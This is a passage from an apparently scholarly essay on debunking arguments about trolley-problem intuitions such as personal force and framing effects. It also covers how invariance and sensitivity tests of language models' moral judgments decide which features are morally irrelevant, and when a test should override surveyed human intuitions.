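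The consistency argument therefore casts doubt on holding both verdicts, and on principles supported only by that pair of verdicts. Kumar and May's example is the principle of double effect, which loses support if people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently for an irrelevant reason. But force accounts for less than half of that difference, so the argument is much stronger against judging the pole and trapdoor cases differently, and no well-known principle was designed to distinguish those two.

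Bruni rejects Kumar and Campbell's second step on Greene's behalf. Greene would say that people approve of using the switch because five lives outnumber one, and almost everyone thinks that the number of lives matters. The approval would then respond to something relevant and the condemnation of the push to something irrelevant, so only the condemnation would be in doubt. This reply fails for people who approve of the switch but condemn the push, because both acts sacrifice one person to save five. If someone approves of that sacrifice only when nobody has to push, his approval depends on the absence of force as much as his condemnation depends on its presence. His condemnation also responds to something relevant, since the push kills a man. Bruni's point does protect people who count lives and approve of both acts, since their verdicts are consistent.

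Consequentialist intuitions can be consistent and still be wrong. Berker's third worry about the argument from morally irrelevant factors is that these intuitions may also be faulty, because they ignore things that matter. Deontologists complain, for example, that consequentialists treat every value as something to be promoted. On that view, someone who values honesty should tell a lie whenever it would prevent two similar lies, and many people think this misunderstands honesty. Deontologists also complain that consequentialism is incompatible with integrity, because it can require a person to abandon the commitments that make his life his own for a slightly better overall outcome.

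An experiment like Greene's could not detect this fault, for the same reason that an invariance test passes a model that always gives the same answer. A researcher would need something like a sensitivity test for people, but the two sides disagree about which features are relevant. Greene also cites as evidence the consequentialist verdicts of patients with damage to the emotional parts of the brain. Berker notes that many of these patients make disastrous moral decisions in their own lives. It is therefore awkward to rely on them for the psychology and then advise everyone to disregard the judgments that depend on the damaged parts.

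### How many people would answer differently

In the experiment in New York and Boston, 31 per cent of respondents approved of pushing the workman by hand and 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. Each respondent judged only one version, but the two percentages limit how many people would judge the versions differently. Out of every 100 people, at least 32 (63 minus 31) would approve of the trapdoor but not the push. The total would be higher if some approved of the push but not the trapdoor. The table shows the two extremes for 100 typical respondents.

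| Verdicts | Fewest people who answer differently | Most people who answer differently |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of both | 31 | 0 |
| Approve of the trapdoor only | 32 | 63 |
| Approve of the push only | 0 | 31 |
| Reject both | 37 | 6 |
| Total who answer differently | 32 | 94 |

The true number is probably close to 32, because it is hard to see why many people would allow the push but forbid the trapdoor.

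These figures also give a minimum rate of error if force is irrelevant and the cases do not differ in any other way that matters, because the cases then share one right answer. If killing the workman is wrong in both cases, 31 per cent of people are mistaken about the push and 63 per cent about the trapdoor, an average of 47 per cent. If it is permissible in both, the figures are 69 and 37 per cent, an average of 53 per cent. The average error rate is therefore at least 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

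Most of this error is not due to force. In the middle column of the table, the 32 people who answer differently are each wrong about exactly one of the two cases, which adds 16 points to the average. If the killing is wrong, the other 31 points come from people who approve of both acts and would be mistaken however the workman left the bridge. If force had no effect and 47 per cent approved of each act, the error would still be at least 47 per cent, because people disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. We knew about that disagreement without an experiment.

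The push by hand and the distant switch also differ in touch and distance, though neither seemed to affect the verdicts. The pole and the nearby switch are better matched, and had approval rates of 33 and 59 per cent. On these figures, at least 26 people in 100 would answer the two cases differently, and the average error would be at least 46 per cent.

### Framing effects, and what stability proves

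Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that moral intuitions are unreliable wherever they are subject to framing effects, in which an irrelevant feature of the presentation, such as the wording or the order of the cases, changes people's judgments. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replied that this depends on how often the framing decides the answer. In one study, a man selling a car lies about a defect, and people judge the lie when the buyer is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88 per cent thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton's method is to subtract one percentage from the other, which gives an estimate that about 22 people in 100 would have answered differently if the order had been reversed.

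She collected thirty statistically significant effects of this kind and found that, on average, about 80 per cent of people would have given the same answer under either framing. The figure was below 70 per cent for only four effects, and she doubts all four. Three come from a study with 25 people in each group, and the fourth changed the agent in the story from "Jim" to "you", which could well matter morally. By the same method, about 68 per cent of the verdicts on killing the workman would stay the same if pushing were replaced by a distant switch. So if force is irrelevant, its influence is stronger than that of most framing effects on her list.

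Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80 per cent is reliable enough for an intuition to have some initial justification, though she isn't sure where to draw the line. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is not justified if the chance of error is as high as 45 per cent. But her figure is the share of people who give the same answer under both framings, not the chance that an answer is correct. If 20 people in 100 change their answers, each of them is wrong under one of the two framings, so framing alone guarantees an average error of only 10 per cent. The 80 who don't change their answers may be wrong both times. About 68 per cent of the verdicts on the workman are stable, yet at least 47 per cent are mistaken. That error rate exceeds Sinnott-Armstrong's limit, but mainly because people disagree, which is a different objection to moral intuitions from the one he was making.

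Averaging over everyone also obscures a difference between the verdicts. Demaree-Cotton notes that people whose answer goes against the framing probably did not get it from the framing. Someone who approves of pushing the workman would presumably approve of the trapdoor too. The doubt therefore applies to the verdicts of the 69 in 100 people who condemn the push and the 63 in 100 who approve of the trapdoor. If 32 in 100 change their answer between the two cases, then 46 per cent of those who condemn the push do so only because it involves force, and 51 per cent of those who approve of the trapdoor do so only because it doesn't. By this measure, the consequentialist verdict depends on force slightly more often than the deontological one.

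Studies that vary the order of the cases also find that the deontological verdict is more stable. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues that Demaree-Cotton includes, 94 per cent of people found it acceptable to turn the trolley when they judged the switch case first, but only 78 per cent did after judging the footbridge case. Their verdicts on pushing hardly changed (46 and 48 per cent). In the study with 25 people in each group, the share who said that the agent should not turn the trolley rose from 32 to 68 per cent when people read the least acceptable cases first, while the share against pushing rose only from 76 to 80 per cent. So if instability counts against a judgment, it counts more against approving of turning the trolley than against disapproving of pushing. The verdict against pushing could still be wrong, because a stable judgment can be mistaken.

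Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers are less influenced than other people by the order of the cases, and Demaree-Cotton gives their results. One question was about a story in which an agent either takes a vest from someone or fails to give him one. Another was whether killing one person as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect.

| Group | Said that the act and the omission in the vest story are morally equal (act first / omission first) | Said that killing as a means is worse (side-effect cases first / means cases first) |
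|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 44% / 33% | 46% / 53% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 42% / 23% | 51% / 55% (not significant) |
| Philosophers | 38% / 25% | 62% / 46% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate in ethics | 38% / 17% | 59% / 40% (not significant) |

In the vest story, order affected the specialists in ethics about as much as anyone else. Order also shifted philosophers' acceptance of the general principle by 16 points, more than it did for non-academics. The shift was even larger among the specialists, but it was not statistically significant. So a general judgment may be unstable too, at least when someone has just applied it to cases. Philosophers were much steadier on the principle that killing is worse than letting die, which 54 per cent accepted after one order and 58 per cent after the other.

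Other researchers dispute what can be concluded from such figures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments comparing different groups cannot accurately measure how much framing changes people's judgments, and they ran a study in which the same people judged under more than one framing. The table of extremes for the workman illustrates the problem, since the same two percentages are consistent with anywhere from 32 to 94 people answering differently. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free* that even if people's verdicts are fairly stable, we should also consider how framing affects the strength of their intuitions. In the speedboat experiment, for example, the average rating was below "permissible" whether the agent pushed the passenger or accelerated, but force still lowered it by a whole point out of seven. Counting only the people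 who change sides may miss such an effect.

### Strong influence on few beliefs, weak influence on many

A debunker who wants to discredit a large class of moral beliefs has to show that some influence on all of them is both bad and strong. Kumar and May argue that these two aims conflict, and call this the debunker's dilemma. Clearly bad influences usually have little effect on most moral beliefs, and influences that have a large effect on many of them are usually not clearly bad.

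Psychologists have tested how disgust affects moral judgment by having people judge others' behaviour while smelling something foul. The smell is not evidence that the behaviour is wrong, but its effect on the verdicts is tiny. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies and found no significant effect once they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Disgust at the behaviour itself, such as a politician's corruption, may have much more influence, but it is often a response to something that really is wrong.

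In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) applies the dilemma to Greene's argument. May agrees that pushing alone is irrelevant, but objects that people respond mainly to pushing combined with intention, which is not obviously irrelevant. Kumar and May compare this combination to battery, a legal category that many people consider morally important.

The dilemma is a serious problem for Greene's attempt to discredit deontological intuitions in general, but less so for the consistency argument. To show that someone has no good reason to judge two cases differently, the debunker needs to find only what causes the difference between the verdicts, even if it isn't the main cause of either one. The 37 people in 100 who would condemn both the push and the trapdoor may never have been influenced by force, and the debunker doesn't need to discredit their judgments.

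"Weak influence" is also ambiguous. If framing changes 20 per cent of answers, it might have a 20 per cent chance of changing any given answer, or it might always change the answers of one person in five and no one else's. In the second case, most people could keep nearly all their confidence but a minority should lose a great deal, and nobody could tell from the average which group they were in. Demaree-Cotton says that the experiments had not distinguished these possibilities and suspects that the truth is somewhere between them. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reject May's estimates of how strongly framing affects moral judgment, and argue that framing would be a problem even if the estimates were right.

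### Being influenced by a feature and treating it as a reason

A feature can influence a judgment without being the reason for it. A teacher may give untidy essays lower marks because she thinks untidiness is a fault in an essay, or because untidy writing tires her so much that she skips paragraphs and misses good arguments. In both cases her marks depend on something irrelevant. In the first case she counted untidiness against the pupil, so she should correct the mark. In the second, untidiness wasn't her reason for the mark, and she needs to read the essay again.

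Experiments that vary one feature and compare the verdicts show only that the feature has an influence. To discredit a verdict directly, a debunker would have to show that people treat the irrelevant feature as a reason for it. Demaree-Cotton accepts this in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology* and gives up the assumption behind her earlier calculation about framing, because an irrelevant influence can lead to a sound judgment. For example, a bus passenger can soundly judge that a theft took place even if she saw it only because of where she sat.

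If force likewise only makes people attend to the victim, their approval of the trapdoor is in doubt. If people count force itself against the push, their condemnation of the push is in doubt instead. So we can tell which verdict to doubt from the mechanism, but not from the sizes of the effects.

Many people in Cushman and colleagues' study cited contact when explaining their judgments, which is some evidence that people treat it as a reason. But people often invent explanations, as the shoppers did with the stockings. A better test would make people think harder about the victim of the trapdoor, for instance by describing his fall and death in as much detail as the push. If approval of the trapdoor then dropped to the level of approval of the push, that would suggest that people had been overlooking the killing. If it did not drop, that would support the theory that people treat force itself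 as a reason.

### A survey as evidence of relevance

A person who has to decide whether force matters may use the surveyed verdicts as evidence, in which case probabilities can show what a debunking argument does to that evidence. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that, before seeing any survey, she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that force is morally relevant. She expects people to judge the push and the trapdoor differently with a chance of 0.8 if force is relevant, since people often notice what matters. If force is irrelevant, she gives a difference a chance of only 0.2. The survey then finds a difference, and Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that force is relevant:

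(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The survey has roughly doubled the probability that force is relevant, because the difference was four times as likely if force is relevant as if it is irrelevant.

A debunker now gives her a reason to expect the difference whether or not force matters in itself. He might use Greene's account of how people learn from experience to feel strongly against pushing. If this convinces her completely, she raises the 0.2 to 0.8, and her probability returns to where it started, at 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.3. If it convinces her only partly, her probability falls only part of the way back to 0.3.

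| Chance that people would judge the cases differently if force is irrelevant | Probability that force is relevant, after the survey |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 |

So a successful undercutting argument makes the survey worthless as evidence and returns her to her earlier probability of 0.3. To push the probability lower, the debunker would have to show that people were *more* likely to judge the cases differently if force is irrelevant than if it is relevant, and an account of how people acquired the intuition gives no reason to think so. Kumar and May similarly hold that debunking a belief should lead people to withhold judgment rather than deny it. But withholding judgment does not require a probability of one half. Someone who started at 0.7 would rise to about 0.9 after the survey and return to 0.7 after the debunking, and would still think that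 force probably matters.

The argument from morally irrelevant factors differs in taking the irrelevance of force as a premise. Someone certain of that premise already gives zero credence to the view that force matters, so no survey can change that, and the debunker has nothing to undercut. Someone unsure whether force matters cannot use the premise, and needs an explanation of the verdicts that would be plausible even if she had no opinion about force.

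It is also difficult to raise the 0.2 to 0.8 without raising the other figure. If people learn to dislike pushing whether or not force is relevant, and some would also notice if it were, then the probability of a difference if force is relevant would rise too, perhaps to 0.95. The survey would then still be very weak evidence that force is relevant, raising the probability of that from 0.3 to about 0.34.

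Asking more people does not help much either. The large replication by Bago and colleagues makes it very likely that people in general judge the push more harshly, but the calculation already assumes this. If they all acquired the same aversion in the same way, their agreement is no better evidence that force matters than the judgment of a much smaller group.

Returning to the starting figure makes sense only if that figure did not already reflect the suspect intuition. A woman who shares the feeling against pushing may have settled on 0.3 partly because of it. If her feeling counted for as much as the survey did, her starting figure would have been about 0.1 without it, and an argument that undercuts the feeling should bring her down to that.

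## How tests of AI judgments choose irrelevant features

Invariance tests differ widely in how their irrelevant features are chosen, and some choices are much easier to defend than others.

### Answer labels and unrelated stories

The safest feature for a tester to change is the way a case is presented. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral verdicts could shift when the answer options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". The facts are the same under either label, so the tester needs no disputed moral premise to call the labels irrelevant. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not stand, because the presentation of the options had distorted the results.

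Putting an unrelated story before the case is a slightly riskier choice. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took the idea for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* from psychology experiments in which, for example, the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make people more helpful. They chose 30 short stories and 30 photographs from two databases in which people had rated how pleasant each item was. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The unpleasant items included a story about a foul smell and a picture of rubbish.

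The researchers decided for themselves which stories were irrelevant to the moral question. They removed stories with a moral lesson, and stories about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because such events might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They rewrote the rest so that the events happened to "you", and put the word "Later" between the story and the moral question.

Their most striking result is that unpleasant stories made one very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, over 30 per cent less likely, on average, to choose the action that follows a moral rule, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant and neutral stories also made it less likely to follow the rule, and unpleasant stories did not lower that likelihood by much more than 10 per cent compared with neutral ones in any of the four models. So most of the shift in Llama came from adding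 a story of any kind. GPT-4.1, the one large model, showed no statistically reliable effect when it judged other people's conduct. The photographs had very little effect on the two models that saw them.

Hardly anyone would say that a foul smell earlier in the day makes it acceptable to ignore an injured person. Borderline cases are less clear, and Shaw and colleagues call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual". By removing the bereavement stories, they accepted that a bad enough experience can matter.

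The model may also be predicting what someone will do instead of judging what he ought to do. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it took a story about a messy roommate as a clue to the user's mood, and so to what the user was likely to do. Mood can help predict what someone will do, even though it is irrelevant to what he ought to do. A tester who wants a moral judgment should therefore ask explicitly what the person ought to do. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and increased it in some of them. Letting them reason first reduced the effect in clear cases but did not eliminate it.

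### Extra details in MORPH-1K

Kilov and colleagues tested much newer and larger models with the same 30 stories and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their test set, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short moral cases written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, first without noise and then with five kinds of noise: a pleasant story, a neutral story, an unpleasant story, an unrelated earlier conversation, and extra details within the case.

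The noise reliably changed the number of features listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. To test whether the content had changed too, the researchers used a program that scores how similar two features are in meaning, from −1 to 1. Each model's lists with and without noise had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from two unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues concluded that noise changes how models divide up and word their lists more than it changes the moral content.

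This comparison can detect a model that has lost track of the case. A much weaker model, included as a check, scored close to or below 0.61 under several kinds of noise. But the comparison could easily miss a small change that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, and with noise it omits only that the victim did not consent, a fact that might decide the verdict. The program matches each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averages the scores. If the best match for the missing feature scores 0.6 instead of 0.85, the average falls by only 0.025, which is within the normal variation between cases. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the changed counts may reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

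The stories and the earlier conversations are separate from the case, so it is easy to accept that they are irrelevant. It is harder to justify treating the extra details as irrelevant. GPT-5.4 wrote them, and the researchers kept a new version only if it had a lower proportion of morally loaded words, as measured by a standard dictionary. They then asked for further details that might matter morally in other circumstances but not in this one. Two experts read a sample of the altered cases, and after 30 cases they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

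The dictionary cannot detect every relevant addition. In a story about a fire, adding that the building has forty flats lowers the proportion of moral words but raises the number of people in danger. The experts would notice this, but they read only a small sample. Even if they found nothing wrong in 30 randomly chosen cases, they could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about one case in ten had a faulty addition.

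Kilov and colleagues do not use one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity, because they would first have to know that the grader was morally sensitive. But a model also needs moral sensitivity to write morally irrelevant details, and GPT-5.4 was one of the eight models they tested. The experts' 30 cases are therefore the main evidence that the details are irrelevant.

### One tester's bias is another's moral reason

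Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, also made their cases more emotional, but they described emotion as a morally relevant dimension. They took dilemmas from one of the collections that Shaw and colleagues used and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, another vividly described the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and another replaced a stranger with someone close to the agent, such as a family member.

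Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the increase was about 12 points for closeness, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for the stated benefits. The two teams' results are compatible, since a victim's terrified screams have more to do with a decision to help him than a smell that morning does. The screams may also be evidence of how badly he is suffering, even if the writer meant to keep the outcome the same.

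However, Sauter and Schirmer call these features relevant because psychologists have found that they shift people's judgments. A debunker accepts that finding but denies that it shows the features are relevant. For closeness, this denial is a serious possibility because there is an evolutionary explanation of why people favour their families. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system may need to be less sensitive to these features and a personal assistant more sensitive, and they do not argue that models should always respond to them.

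Whether a test result looks good or bad can depend on which features the tester labels irrelevant. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same dilemmas as text and as pictures. In text, the models generally preferred to save the young over the old, women over men and the poor over the rich. In pictures, these preferences shrank towards zero, which the researchers describe as a collapse of social values. A tester who considered the victim's sex irrelevant would have called the weaker preference for saving women an improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call the influence of such characteristics "demographic bias".

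### A preference for doing nothing

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, so treating this difference as irrelevant in a test means taking a side in an old dispute. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models on 13 pairs of cases, with the outcomes of acting and doing nothing swapped within each pair. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *OMIT the Action* that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a stronger preference for inaction in the models than in people.

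Lee and colleagues extended the method to 218 pairs. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether you will have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. If a model answers "no" both times, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, and two "yes" answers action bias. Answering "yes" to one question and "no" to the other leads to the same outcome in both versions.

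| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often. These rates would be lower for ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which simulated philosophers (a language model instructed to answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and so on) consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the models answered "no" to both questions in about 30 per cent of these cases, compared with about 12 per cent of the cases left out.

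The test also cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. Oh and Demberg's finding about labels is a reason to worry about this. The researchers could check by also asking whether you will let your friend go ahead, so that "yes" would mean doing nothing.

Even a genuine preference for inaction need not be a mistake. Someone may think that she should not order a killing but has no duty to prevent one, and so answer "no" to both questions about the deer. Cushman and colleagues found that people readily defend this distinction between action and omission. Yet Lee and colleagues treat two "no" answers as inconsistent, even when they come from the simulated Kantian, because the two answers favor different outcomes. That is a fault only if the outcome should settle the verdict.

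In another of their examples, a model advises a patient to go ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but not to arrange the same operation if it isn't. This looks worse, since the patient's condition and the risks are the same. But an operation is normally scheduled because a doctor recommended it, so being scheduled is a proxy for medical advice. The test writer has to state that the medical advice is the same in both versions.

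### Whether models object to pushing

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of models with people on disputed features. It used 62 moral stories from four psychology papers, and two experts marked the features of each, including personal force and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The models gave these features different weights from people. When the possible answers were yes, no and ambiguous, GPT-4 agreed with people most often of the models, on 42 per cent of the stories. But people were divided on 29 of the 62 stories, so a model that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with them on 47 per cent. Overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether a model responds to the same features as people.

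*A moral Turing test* later reported that two older GPT-3.5 models reproduced the familiar difference between judgments about Greene's personal and impersonal dilemmas. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave the switch and footbridge cases to eight newer models. Mistral declined to choose in either case. The other seven approved of using the switch, but six of them refused to push the man. Gemini approved of the push on the grounds that the numbers of people killed and saved were the same.

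Neuman and colleagues say the models reproduced the significance that people attach to personal force and intention. Their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two, or rule out that other differences between the cases explain the result. The short explanations they list for the six refusals mention intentional killing, direct killing, murder and the use of a person as an instrument, but none mentions the agent's muscles. Both cases had also very likely appeared many times in the models' training text.

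Yang and colleagues designed a better test, varying personal force, intention and self-interest independently to give eight versions of each dilemma. Making the harm a means lowered the odds that Llama-3.2-90B would choose to act by about a third when the dilemmas were in text, but raised them slightly when they were in pictures. LLaVA-v1.6-34B was less willing to act in text when the agent would benefit, but more willing in pictures. The researchers analyzed all three features and selected only statistically reliable effects to discuss, and their main results don't cover personal force. This suggests that force had little effect on its own, though a reported result would be stronger evidence. It also leaves open whether models respond to force combined with intention, as people seem to.

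### A verdict learned from text

Greene attributes people's alarm at pushing to what pushing has usually led to in their own or their ancestors' lives. This cannot directly explain a language model's verdict, because a model has never pushed anybody and has no bodily aversion to pushing. Neuman and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how people describe the moral importance of force, and that later safety training may strengthen the pattern. They cannot test this properly because companies do not reveal enough about how they train their models.

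An argument that undercuts the human footbridge intuition also makes a model's agreement with it worthless as further evidence. A defender of the intuition might say that the models support her because they condemn the push without feeling any alarm, but they learned from people who do feel it. Someone who has never tasted an oyster, but has read in a dozen novels that oysters are disgusting, adds nothing to the novelists' evidence by agreeing with them. If people would condemn the push whether or not force matters, they would write the same things about it either way, and a model trained on their writing would learn the same verdict.

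The models' training text contains arguments as well as reactions. Philosophers have written about why it is wrong to use a person as a means, and a model may refuse to push because it has learned to apply their arguments. An account of how people acquire their alarm would not directly undercut that verdict. The debunker would also have to show that the arguments persuade people only because of the alarm, as Greene claims about the principle of double effect. A tester can't tell whether a model used these arguments by reading its explanation, because the model may have reached its verdict in some other way and then supplied a standard argument, much as the shoppers praised the knit of their stockings.

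Unfamiliar stories would help show what a model has learned. A model might refuse to push the man off the footbridge but ignore force in a new story about a speedboat. It may then have learned only what people say about trolleys. Neuman and colleagues recommend writing new pairs of stories that differ in one feature, and asking the questions repeatedly in separate conversations.

The argument from morally irrelevant factors does not depend on whether a model learned a distinction from novels, philosophers or safety training. Where the model learned it does matter to someone who wants to use the model's verdicts as evidence about morality, or to explain and correct them.

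### What the parts of a model respond to

Researchers can remove a small part of a language model and see whether its moral verdicts change, which they cannot do with a healthy person. A change does not by itself show what the part responds to. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that a prompt ending in "is morally" has moral content, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A part that affects the answer could be responding to any of these.

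To separate these kinds of difference, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a moral standard, in some other standard such as good manners or prudence, or only in how good a thing or situation is. Five annotators who did not know the purpose of the study rated the pairs. The researchers had decided in advance to keep a pair only if it met several conditions, including that at least four annotators saw the intended kind of difference and agreed on which version was better. Of 242 pairs, 227 passed. This is a far more thorough check than two experts reading 30 cases, but the annotators were sorting kinds of standard and did not have to decide whether a disputed feature makes a killing worse.

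In all 14 models, the attention heads (parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that affected moral verdicts also affected verdicts about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Their share of the total effect was the same in moral pairs as in pairs about other standards when the prompt contained the word "morally", and slightly smaller when it did not. Liga and colleagues also removed these heads while models judged 400 scenarios from an existing moral test. This reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

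The models represent which standard is at stake, and removing that information slightly weakened the moral verdicts of most models tested. But many internal features that seemed to detect morality mostly responded to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. Early brain studies of moral judgment had a similar problem, because the areas they linked to emotion are also active in other kinds of thinking.

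The same confusion could arise over personal force. A part of a model that makes it condemn pushing the workman might respond to the agent's use of his own strength, to killing as a means or to the word "push". To find out which, researchers would have to compare how the part affects the model's judgments of killings by hand described without that word, killings by machine, and harmless pushes, such as a father pushing his daughter on a swing.

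## When a test should override a surveyed intuition

Suppose a survey finds that people judge a case differently when one feature changes, and a test author suspects that the feature is morally irrelevant. She can write an invariance test, write a sensitivity test or leave the feature unscored. If she leaves it unscored, she still gives the model both versions of the case and publishes how often its verdicts differ, but she counts neither matching nor differing verdicts as a failure.

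### The conditions for overriding

Only the invariance test overrides the people in the survey. An author should write one against their verdicts only if the evidence meets five conditions, which she can check in this order:

1. The case sensitivity replicates.
2. The feature itself causes it, and not a confound, meaning some other difference between the surveyed cases.
3. People deny that the feature matters when someone asks them directly.
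4. No proxy differs between the two cases in the test.
5. The opposite intuition, that the feature does not matter, has faced the same scrutiny.

This order saves work. If the difference between the verdicts was a fluke, there is no intuition to override. If a confound produced the difference, the author has to start again with the confound as the suspected influence.

Replication has become harder to judge because researchers recruit many respondents online, and some of them let a chatbot answer. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30 and 90 per cent of online responses may be inauthentic or fraudulent, a range so wide that the true share is largely unknown. They also cite evidence that 3 to 7 per cent can be enough to distort a result. An author who relies on a contaminated survey may be comparing one language model with others. The main trolley experiments are probably unaffected,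 since they were published before capable chatbots were widely available.

People's direct denials that a feature matters are useful evidence because a debunking argument does not automatically undermine them. If people have simply learned to dislike pushing, that dislike should lead them to say that pushing matters, so someone who condemns the push but says that the pushing makes no difference is denying what her own reaction inclines her to say. An author may still overrule people who insist that a feature matters, as she should if they say that foreigners' lives count for less, but then she has to discredit their general answer as well as their verdicts on cases.

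An author can have good evidence that a survey isolated a feature and still write a pair of stories that doesn't. A shortened story may let readers imagine a struggle or a bungled plan that the surveyed stories ruled out. Shaw and colleagues removed the stories about bereavement to guard against a similar problem.

The judgment that a feature does not matter can also have a bad source. People may deny that force matters only because the claim sounds crude when stated baldly, or because they can't quickly think of a reason for it. Or the judgment may be stable only because it leaves out too much, as deontologists say of consequentialist intuitions.

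### How sure the author has to be

Evidence rarely meets a condition perfectly, so the author also has to decide how much doubt she can accept. Let *p* be the chance that the feature is irrelevant. Let *a* be the cost of demanding invariance when the feature does matter, and *b* the gain from demanding it when the feature does not, both compared with leaving the feature unscored. Demanding invariance does more good than harm on average if

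*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*

which is the same as *p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the author should demand invariance only when the chance that the feature is irrelevant is above 0.8. These numbers, and those in the table below, are invented for illustration. Making *a* larger than *b* is reasonable, though, if developers will train models on the results. Training on a mistaken invariance test teaches the model to ignore a sound distinction, and the loss is hidden because the model then passes the test. If the author instead leaves an irrelevant feature unscored, readers of her report can still see that the model responds to it.

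The same reasoning applies to sensitivity tests. If errors are weighted as before, the author should demand sensitivity only when the chance that the feature is relevant is above 0.8. She should not score features whose chance of relevance is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The table follows two authors who begin with different opinions about whether a feature is morally relevant. As in the earlier calculation, both first assume that people are four times as likely to judge the cases differently if the feature is relevant. A debunking argument then convinces both that people would do so even if it were irrelevant. Finally, both learn that people deny the feature's relevance when asked directly, which they think is four times as likely if it is irrelevant.

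| What the authors have learned | Chance of irrelevance, first author | What she should write | Chance of irrelevance, second author | What she should write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | Leave unscored | 0.30 | Leave unscored |
| People judge the two cases differently | 0.37 | Leave unscored | 0.10 | Sensitivity test |
| A debunking argument fully explains the difference | 0.70 | Leave unscored | 0.30 | Leave unscored |
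| People deny the relevance when asked directly | 0.90 | Invariance test | 0.63 | Leave unscored |

The debunking argument does not give either author enough reason to write an invariance test, though it does remove the second author's reason for a sensitivity test. The first author can demand invariance only after the direct denials, which multiply her odds that the feature is irrelevant by four, from 7 to 3 to 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90.

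Her conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of four. Even if denials were only 1.7 times likelier when the feature is irrelevant, they would take her from 0.7 to about 0.8. Her conclusion depends more on how people will use the test. If researchers only want to study models and nobody trains on the results, a mistaken label does less damage. If *a* equals *b*, the threshold falls to 0.5, and her original 0.7 would be enough.

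### Personal force

The evidence that people respond to personal force easily meets the first condition, because the effect appeared in every group of countries in the large replication. It comes close to meeting the second, because the pole and nearby trapdoor cases differ in very little apart from force. Greene writes that if something else does distinguish them, "it's not going to be morally relevant". That is too hasty, because the workman can resist the pole but not the trapdoor. Stating in the scenario that he has fainted would remove this difference.

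The third condition is the obstacle. Few of the explanations that Cushman and colleagues collected denied that contact matters, and they did not ask about force. People asked directly might say that force matters or that it doesn't. Until someone asks them, the author who begins at 0.7 should leave force unscored and report how often a model forbids using the pole but allows using the trapdoor.

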